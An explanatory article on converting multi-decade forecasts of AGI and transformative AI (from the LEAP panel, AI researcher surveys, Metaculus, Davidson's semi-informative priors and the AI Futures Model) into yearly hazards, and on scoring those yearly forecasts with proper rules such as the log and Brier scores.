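# Splitting long-range forecasts of transformative AI into yearly forecasts that can be scored

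## What does an AI timeline forecast claim, and why is it hard to check?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability or have a certain effect on the world. Most forecasts concern the arrival of transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that has a large and lasting effect on economic growth, living standards or human survival. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most work, though definitions differ. Because the date is uncertain, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible arrival years, usually with some probability that the event never happens.

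News reports and summaries tend to quote only the median of the distribution, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. This leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Two people may both have a median of 2050, but one thinks arrival before 2045 is almost impossible while the other sees a one-in-ten chance within two years, which is a big difference for anyone making plans now.

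Published forecasts differ in how quickly the probability rises as well as in their dates, as two examples in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* show. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the median estimate was a 25% chance by the early 2030s of AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans, and a 50% chance by 2047. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. The probability takes about fifteen years to rise from 25% to 50% in the survey and four years on Metaculus. The survey median also doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed, with some expecting the event within a few years and others in hundreds.

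### The basic terms

The cumulative probability is the probability that the event happens by a given date. The survival probability is the probability that it has not happened by that date, so the two add up to 100%. The yearly hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened earlier.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance that it arrives by the end of 2031. The survival probability at the end of 2030, which is the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, is 80%. The forecaster assigns 8 percentage points to arrival during 2031, so the yearly hazard for 2031 is 8 divided by 80, or 10%. The hazard is higher than 8% because it covers only the cases in which AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030.

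Grading such a number requires a rule that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Some rules that look fair reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. For example, a rule might count the outcome as 1 if AGI arrives in 2031 and 0 if it does not, and set the penalty to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes 10% and says so expects a penalty of 0.18, but would expect only 0.10 by saying 0%. The rule therefore rewards people for calling unlikely things impossible. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the expected penalty is then 0.09 for an honest 10% and 0.10 for either 0% or 20%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The squared version, called the Brier score, is one of the best-known proper scoring rules.

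### One answer, decades late

A proper scoring rule can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. A forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 may not be scored until 2050. Because the probability is 50%, it will get the same score whether or not AGI arrives by then. One outcome also can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts of different events, and the arrival of AGI is only one event.

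*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred and so no forecaster has a track record on it. Old predictions are a poor substitute because most were informal and had vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically. The review cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 past predictions and could not tell experts' forecasts apart from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed.

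A good record on other questions may not carry over to timeline forecasts either. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a person can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by next year and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, have no particular expertise in AI. Nobody has evidence on how much weight each group deserves. The review therefore rates the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low, and that of the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high.

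Long-range forecasts on other subjects are also hard to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, examines the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and finds little to learn from. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but it came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources that researchers later found disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only from age 15. Most forecasters gave no probabilities. Some studies did not use a proper scoring rule, even though their organisers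 planned to check the answers.

Better question-writing can fix most of these faults, but it can't shorten the wait for results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the studies that come closest to a proper test of long-range forecasting. In one of them, experts answered political and economic questions with horizons of up to 25 years. Open Philanthropy notes that when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. Most questions in his later Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months, so they could be scored quickly but didn't test long-range forecasting.

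### What counts as arrival

The date in a forecast depends more on the definition of AGI than on most arguments about technology. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability arrives when a system with the required ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when people use it widely in products and work. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

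In Grace's survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later target requires economic deployment as well as capability. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. It suggests that respondents either imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, for reasons other than skill, or had not thought the questions through. Deployment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since electrification, a standard example of slow adoption, took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings of one question move the median by ten to fifteen years.

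Surveys also define the same term differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while Grace's surveys define it as one that beats humans at every task. Part of any difference between their median forecasts may therefore come from the change in definition rather than a change in expert opinion.

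The problem is worse for forecasting platforms, because somebody eventually has to declare the question resolved. The Metaculus question has four concrete conditions. 80,000 Hours objects that they are too strict because they include general robotic ability, which lags behind the rest of the field, and too lax because they leave out long independent projects and new scientific ideas. So AI might do most remote office work while the question stays open, or meet all four conditions and still be unable to do that work. Sarma and colleagues add that criteria concrete enough to check are nearly always narrower than what people mean by AGI, and therefore easier to meet. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of the surveys.

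Two forecasts that define transformative AI differently are forecasts of different events, so a difference between their scores may have nothing to do with the forecasters' skill.

### Who makes the forecasts

Current forecasts come from several sources. Surveys such as Grace's ask large numbers of AI researchers for dates or probabilities. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine predictions from anyone who takes part, and reward accuracy with scores or through a market. Some researchers build models, the best known of which is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. It estimated when developers could afford as much computation as the human brain performs, by various measures, and gave a median of about 2050. Later versions with updated figures gave dates around 2030. Other researchers extend measured trends, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can finish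 on their own. Financial markets give indirect evidence, since investors who expected an economic upheaval would presumably act on it. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms spend on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but warn that firms may spend simply for fear of falling behind a rival. Company leaders also publish dates, generally the earliest of all. They have the best view of unreleased systems, but also a commercial interest in generating excitement.

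Few of these sources ask the same people precise questions often enough to build up a record. One that does is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

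Panelists receive a survey of five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. From the second year, it plans to repeat earlier questions to see how individuals change their minds. For yes-or-no questions, panelists state a probability. For quantities, they usually give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Some questions resolved as early as the end of 2025, and others run to 2040 and beyond. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether the people who do best on the short-range questions hold different views about the long-range ones. Readers would then at least know whose long-range forecasts to prefer, assuming that skill at short-range questions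 carries over to long-range ones, which has not yet been tested.

Like other volunteer surveys, the panel has uneven response rates and dropout. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences did not change the main results. Dropout may matter more, because the project depends on following the same people. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The panel is still running, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its tenth wave.

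LEAP also settles whether AGI exists in an unusual way, by a vote of its panelists. In the eighth wave, which the institute ran in April and May 2026, panelists had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists, and the median expert's date was 2050, on condition that this happens before 2100. A vote guarantees an answer, but it also means that panelists are forecasting one another's opinions, and most of them may agree that the system exists before it does or only some time afterwards.

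An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of a panel's votes can be mistaken for the probability of an event. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first presented this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario, but it was a predicted share of votes, and an expert could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would vote that way. The institute reworded the result after readers objected.

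Even a well-run panel with a settled definition has to wait for its long-range questions to resolve. Still, a forecast of 50% by 2050 implies a yearly hazard for every year until then, and each yearly forecast can be scored when its year ends. However, a year without AGI is what almost everyone expected, so it may provide very little evidence about who is right. Disagreement causes a second difficulty, because combining several people's forecasts produces yearly numbers that behave differently from any one person's. Market prices also include a risk premium, which reflects how much investors value money in a given outcome rather than how likely they think the outcome is.

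## How is a multi-decade forecast split into yearly ones?

To reach the end of 2050 without AGI, the world has to get through 2027 without it, then 2028, and so on. The method therefore calculates the chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 as the chance that 2027 passes without AGI, times the chance that 2028 does if 2027 did, and so on up to 2050.

### From cumulative probabilities to yearly hazards

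Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the hazard in the second, and S(n) for the survival probability at the end of year n. The chance that the first year passes without the event is 1 − h₁. The second year multiplies this by 1 − h₂, because h₂ applies only if the first year was eventless. After n years:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The formula also works backwards. Since S(n) equals S(n − 1) times 1 − hₙ, two neighbouring survival probabilities are enough to recover the hazard between them:

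hₙ = 1 − S(n) / S(n − 1)

If a forecaster has given a cumulative probability for every year, converting those probabilities into yearly hazards adds no assumptions, because each set of numbers can be calculated from the other.

Published forecasts usually give probabilities for only a few dates, so splitting them into yearly forecasts requires an assumption about the years in between. The simplest is that the hazard is constant between two dates. If the survival probability goes from S(a) to S(b) over m years, the constant hazard is 1 minus the m-th root of S(b)/S(a). A forecast of 50% by the end of 2050, counted from the end of 2026, covers 24 years. The 24th root of 0.5 is about 0.972, which gives a hazard of 2.8% a year. Dividing 50% by 24 gives 2.1%, which is too low because 24 years at that hazard would bring the cumulative probability to only about 40%.

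### A worked example: the LEAP panel

The eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, provides a real forecast to split. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so their probabilities must be multiplied by 80%. A 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, 50% by 2050 becomes 40%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%.

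| End of year | Cumulative probability | Survival probability | Years since the previous row | Yearly hazard in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| 2039 | 20% | 80% | 13 | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 40% | 60% | 11 | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 60% | 40% | 15 | 2.7% |
| 2099 | 80% | 20% | 34 | 2.0% |

The panelists answered in April and May 2026, and counting from then would lower the first hazard to 1.6%. Ignoring the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 causes a larger error, because treating 2050 as the unconditional median gives hazards of 2.2% a year to 2039 and 3.6% a year from 2039 to 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. That is an average hazard of 2.4% a year to 2047, compared with 2.1% a year to 2050 for the experts.

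Multiplying one group median by another gives only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts give 60%, 80% and 100% for AGI before 2100, and 50%, 20% and 80% for arrival by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 30%, 16% and 80% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 30%. An exact split has to start from each person's answers, and combining the resulting curves raises other problems.

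The constant hazard within each row is also an assumption. The jump in the chance of AGI from 1.7% to 2.6% on 1 January 2040 comes from the dates the institute happened to ask about, and presumably no panelist expects it.

Other ways of filling the gap fit the published numbers equally well. Giving every year to 2039 the same number of percentage points makes the hazard 1.5% in 2027 and 1.9% in 2039. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from zero, it is 0.1% in 2027 and 3.2% in 2039, and the cumulative probability is still 20%. A hazard that declines steadily to zero would be 3.2% in 2027 and 0.1% in 2039.

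The panel's published medians are compatible with a 2027 forecast anywhere from 0.1% to 3.2%, and even more extreme curves are possible. This is a problem for scoring because the forecasts that come due first are the least constrained by the medians. Choosing among the curves requires some view of how AI progress works.

### A hazard that stays the same

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, forecast the same event from the start of 2027. A gives it a hazard of 20% a year, B gives it 2%, and both keep their hazard constant.

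A's cumulative probability passes 50% in a little over three years and reaches 89% after ten. B's reaches 18% after ten years and passes 50% after 34. B roughly matches the median LEAP expert. Its steady 2% a year gives cumulative probabilities of 23% by 2039, 38% by 2050, 55% by 2065 and 77% by the end of 2099, all within about five percentage points of the panel's figures. The Metaculus forecasts from February 2026 give a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, or roughly 7% to 10% a year, which is between A's and B's rates.

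A constant hazard means that the event has the same known probability each year if it hasn't already happened. Research progress doesn't raise that probability, and a year without AGI doesn't lower it by suggesting that the problem is harder than expected. If AGI has not arrived by 2037, A will still give it a 20% chance of arriving in the coming year and even odds of arriving within about three years. Few people believe this about a technology that is visibly improving. It is still a useful example, because one number describes the whole forecast and any difference between A's scores and B's must come from that number.

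### A hazard that falls with each failure

People have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s without success, which a forecaster might take as evidence that it is hard. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Davidson worked out how much weight this evidence deserves. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, and asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long people had been trying, what resources had gone into the effort, and that it had not yet succeeded.

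Davidson assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, but that nobody knows whether that chance is one in ten, one in ten thousand, or some other value. Each year without AGI makes the larger values less plausible, so the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance falls even though the true chance stays the same.

The calculation builds on Laplace's rule of succession. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record before working out the success rate. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2). The field of AI dates from 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021, a 1/67 chance in 2022 if it hasn't arrived by then, and so on. The chance of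 still not having AGI at the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in 1957, the first year of trying, and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of success within the first year from 50% to 92%.

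His remedy is to replace the 2 with a larger number, m:

chance of AGI next year = 1 / (N + m)

Before any failures, the formula gives a probability of 1/m, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. It reflects how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it, and he estimates it from comparable cases. Well-funded sciences often reach very ambitious goals within decades, so he wants to give AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which keeps m at or below about 1,000. AGI would also transform society, and he counts only two earlier developments that did so, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Because such developments are rare, he keeps m at or above 100. He would choose about 300 if he had to pick one value, but he stresses that other people would judge the comparisons differently.

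With m at 300, the hazard was 1/364 for 2021. If 2026 also ends without AGI, it will be 1/370 for 2027. Both round to 0.27%, about a seventh of B's hazard. Someone who thought from the start that AGI might take centuries learns very little from six more years without it. Under Laplace's original rule, the same six years lower the hazard much more, from 1/66 to 1/72.

A second setting controls how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of two people who both start at 1/100 and then see 100 failures. The hazard falls to 1/200 if the starting estimate counts as one imaginary success, but only to 1/110 if it counts as ten. Davidson mostly uses one imaginary success.

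He also considers measuring attempts by research effort instead of years. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, compared with about 4% in a typical scientific field, each calendar year counts as more than one ordinary year of attempts. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, or to 15% if attempts are measured by the computation used in research. After weighing these versions together and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These imply average hazards of about 0.5% a year to 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. The later figure is lower partly because he assumes the fast growth in researchers and computation will not last.

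One objection to treating years of research like repeated throws of a die is that research accumulates. Davidson replies that the results depend mainly on the inputs, above all the first-trial probability, and that more realistic models gave similar answers, including one in which AGI requires success at several separate tasks. This reply is reasonable for a probability over decades but weaker for a single year, because when several tasks must be finished, the hazard starts near zero and rises, and 2027 could fall anywhere along that path. As Davidson acknowledges, the method's largest omission is evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this evidence might lower the near-term probabilities, but forecasters who follow current systems closely now think it raises them enormously.

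### A hazard that rises and then falls

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, builds its forecasts from the evidence that Davidson leaves out. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI systems take over the work of improving AI in three stages. In the first, they automate coding, until an "Automated Coder" can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In the second, they automate research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until a "Superhuman AI Researcher" makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, the systems improve themselves. One milestone in this stage is TED-AI, the project's name for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it treats as AGI.

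Automated research speeds up progress, which speeds up the automation of research. But the supply of computing power, money and skilled staff may grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment, which would slow progress. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the project runs many simulations with different values for each.

Counting simulated histories gives the hazard for each year. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 simulated histories reach the end of 2029 without an Automated Coder, and 90 of those get one during 2030. The hazard for 2030 is then 90 divided by 600, or 15%.

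A simplified version of the model shows why the hazard rises. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases its August 2026 forecasts mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters also use company revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but they prefer uplift because it is clearer what level of uplift would amount to an Automated Coder. Their simplified model assumes that the extra speed from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to spring 2028.

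Changing the inputs moves the date by a limited amount. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, would push it back to spring 2030. Plausible inputs therefore put many of the possible arrival dates within a few years of one another, and the hazard rises as those years approach.

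The hazard falls again because, if no Automated Coder has arrived by the late 2030s, the fast simulations were wrong and only those in which some obstacle held progress back remain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project also attributed the long tail of late dates to slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years. Davidson's hazard likewise falls because failure rules out the optimistic possibilities, but in the AI Futures Model there is also a particular period in which success is most likely.

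In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. If the hazard is constant between these dates, it is about 7% a year until mid-2027, 11% a year from then until mid-2032, and 3% a year after that. The August 2026 version has earlier dates but a similar decline in the hazard. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Its hazard averages about 30% a year before 2030 and a little under 20% a year over the next five years. Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the cumulative probabilities to 60% and 80%. This fairly modest change lowers the early hazard by a fifth, to about 24%, and the later one by about a third, to about 13%.

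The latest version, from November 2026, uses the same simulations but discards those that don't fit new evidence. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Half of the simulations that match this speedup produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Taking everything into account, the forecasters think this milestone will probably come during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

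When the forecast is split into years, this puts the peak hazard at the start. TED-AI demands more skill than LEAP's AGI, although LEAP also sets a cost limit and requires a majority vote. Yet the LEAP medians suggest a hazard of about 1.7% for 2027, at least twenty times lower than the project's range. The panelists answered about six months before the METR estimate, but new evidence is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Even A's 20% is well below the project's range.

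The project's forecasts also depend on a condition that LEAP's do not. In August, the forecasters decided to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies halt frontier development in 2027, a year without TED-AI will not show that the forecast was wrong. To get an unconditional hazard, a forecaster also needs to estimate the probability of a slowdown and the chance that TED-AI arrives despite one. For example, a 50% hazard without a slowdown, a 20% chance of a slowdown and a 10% hazard if one happens would give an unconditional hazard of 42%.

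### How the wording of the question changes the hazard

All these calculations start from forecasters' numbers, which depend on how the question is asked. People give inconsistent answers to "What is the probability of AGI by 2043?" and "By what year is there a 50% chance of AGI?", although anyone with a settled view of how the probability of AGI rises over time would answer both consistently.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms. One gave probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The other gave numbers of years and asked for the probability of arrival within each. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the forecast time to a 50% chance was 17 years among respondents asked for years and 34 among those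 asked for probabilities. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The 2023 gap of 17 years is slightly larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual size of a framing effect.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) publishes the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. These are the medians for the same question and the hazards they imply:

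| What the form asked for | Median answers | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The number of years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1% for years 1–5, 3.8% for years 6–20, 5.2% for years 21–50 |
| The probability | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 1.0% for years 1–10, 2.5% for years 11–20, 1.7% for years 21–40 |

The wording of the question affects both the size of the hazard and how it changes over time. The medians from respondents who supplied years imply a hazard that keeps rising, as if AGI becomes steadily harder to avoid. In the other group, the hazard rises and then falls, as if a long delay would point to a deep obstacle. An analyst who saw only one form of the question might mistake an effect of its wording for a pattern in AI progress. In the first five years, which matter most for early scoring, one group's hazard is twice the other's.

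The same effect appears in forecasts for single occupations. The median respondent gave 50% when asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043. When other respondents were asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. For the automation of every occupation within ten years, the median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave 0%. Splitting that forecast into yearly ones gives a hazard of exactly zero for each of the ten years, which is a far stronger claim than most people mean when they write 0% on a survey.

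The survey doesn't establish why the forms produced different answers. Differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to be the cause, since the forms were assigned at random. The numbers in the question may act as hints. Naming a date 40 years away may make such a long wait seem reasonable, while asking when the chance will reach 90% may lead people to assume that it will. It is also unclear which form gives better answers.

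LEAP's AGI question used both approaches, asking panelists first for a probability by a fixed date, 2100, and then for years matching fixed probabilities within that period. The 80% figure comes from the first question. The 20%, 40% and 60% points come from the second, which is the kind that produced earlier dates in Grace's survey. If the same bias affects LEAP's panelists, asking them for the probability of AGI by 2039 would give less than 20%, and the first hazard would be below 1.7%.

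Fitting a curve to the answers can distort them further. Adamczewski points out that any complete curve through three points contains assumptions the respondent never made. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable settings and so can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These cumulative probabilities look close on a graph, but the survival probability, which is used to calculate the hazards, has fallen from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves made little difference to the group's overall forecast, which is more reassuring about the median date than about one person's hazard in a particular year.

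Forecasters can estimate the hazard directly, for example by giving the chance that AGI arrives in 2027 if it has not arrived by the end of 2026. This avoids the need to fill gaps, but the wording may well introduce its own bias, since people find small probabilities hard to judge. Combining the yearly answers into a cumulative probability is a useful check. A forecaster who answers 5% for every year from 2027 to 2050 may think this is cautious, but it amounts to a 71% chance of AGI by the end of 2050.

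## How are the yearly forecasts scored as each year ends?

A forecaster who gave 2027 a hazard of 20% put a 20% probability on AGI arriving that year and 80% on it not arriving. When the year ends, the forecaster's log score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Natural logarithms give the score in nats, and lower scores are better. A forecaster scores 0 for giving the actual outcome a probability of 100%, 0.22 for 80%, 1.61 for 20% and 3.91 for 2%.

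The log score and the Brier score are both proper, but only the log score gives the same total whether a forecaster's whole curve is scored at once or one year at a time.

### Why the yearly log scores add up

Suppose the event comes in year k. For that to happen, every earlier year must pass without it, so the probability that the forecast gave to arrival in year k is

P(k) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ₋₁) × hₖ

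The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−ln P(k) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₖ₋₁) − ln hₖ

The left side is the log score of the whole distribution of arrival dates, and each term on the right is the log score of one yearly forecast. For a year without arrival, 1 − h is the probability given to that outcome, and hₖ is the probability given to arrival in the year it came. The yearly scores therefore add up to the score of the whole distribution. The hazards for later years don't appear, because forecasts that depend on arrival not having happened yet are never scored once it has. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes the general point that predicting event A and then event B earns the same log score as predicting the two together.

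If the event hasn't come by the end of year n, the sum simply stops there:

−ln(1 − h₁) − … − ln(1 − hₙ) = −ln S(n)

This is the log score of the single statement that the event would not happen by the end of year n. It is also the standard log score for censored data, where the observer knows only that the event had not happened by the last date observed.

A's hazard of 20% a year and B's 2% produce these scores:

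| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each eventless year | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| The year of the event | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Total after five eventless years | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| Total if the event comes in year three | 2.06 | 3.95 |

*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) explains that the difference between two total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. A gave five eventless years a probability of 32.8% and B gave them 90.4%, so this factor, here the likelihood ratio, is about 2.8 in B's favour. A gave arrival in year three a probability of 12.8% and B gave it 1.9%, a ratio of about 6.7 in A's favour. Someone who started with even odds between A and B would be 73% confident in B after five eventless years, or 87% confident in A if the event came in year three. Statisticians also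 use the likelihood ratio to test one hypothesis against another, and *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that a test built on the censored log score corresponds to a Neyman–Pearson test, the most powerful kind for a given rate of false alarms.

Summing the yearly scores also reduces the problem of gaps in published forecasts. Under the median LEAP forecasts, the score for a 2027 without AGI could be 0.001 or 0.033, depending on which curve an analyst uses to fill the gap before 2039. But if 2039 ends without AGI, the total from 2027 onwards will be 0.22 for all of those curves, because it depends only on the 80% survival probability they share for that date. If AGI arrives earlier, for example in 2031, the total will depend on the curve's shape.

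A poor forecaster can still have a low total. Someone who gives AGI a 0% chance every year scores a perfect 0 until it arrives, and then receives an infinite penalty that later good forecasts can't offset. The surveyed AI researchers who gave full automation within ten years a 0% chance would risk this penalty. Organisers who use the log score therefore need to tell people in advance that 0% means impossible, or set a minimum probability such as 0.1%.

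Some people find the log score's infinite penalty too harsh and prefer another proper score. The argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) reports that, among smooth scores for continuous outcomes such as an arrival time, only the log score and its rescaled versions are proper and have this property. Under any other smooth proper score, a forecaster's score for arrival in 2031 can depend on how they divided their probability between 2040 and 2060.

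### How other scores handle a forecast with no outcome yet

Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has many scores for such cases, but several popular ones are not proper.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) give a general method for constructing proper scoring rules, building on earlier work by de Punder and colleagues. The method keeps the forecaster's distribution unchanged up to the last observed date and combines all the probability beyond that date into one outcome, "not yet". Any scoring rule that is proper for ordinary forecasts can then be applied to this shortened list of outcomes and remains proper. After five eventless years, A's forecast becomes 20% for year one, 16%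 for year two, 12.8% for year three, 10.2% for year four, 8.2% for year five and 32.8% for "not yet", and it is scored against the outcome "not yet".

The recipe gives the censored log score described above, as well as versions of the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS measures how far the whole curve of cumulative probabilities is from what happened. It is the squared gap between the curve and the outcome, added up over time, where the outcome is 0 until the event and 1 from then on. In the table, F(t) is the cumulative probability at time t, f(t) is its rate of increase, and c is the cut-off, the last date that observers will check.

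| Score | If the event comes at time y, before c | If there is no event by c |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −ln f(y) | −ln(1 − F(c)) |
| Brier score for a date τ before c | (1 − F(τ))² if the event came by τ, otherwise F(τ)² | F(τ)² |
| CRPS | ∫ F(t)² dt from 0 to y, plus ∫ (1 − F(t))² dt from y to c | ∫ F(t)² dt from 0 to c |

For yearly forecasts, the probability of arrival in year k replaces f(y), and a sum over year-ends replaces the integrals. Every forecaster gets a Brier score of zero for any date after the cut-off.

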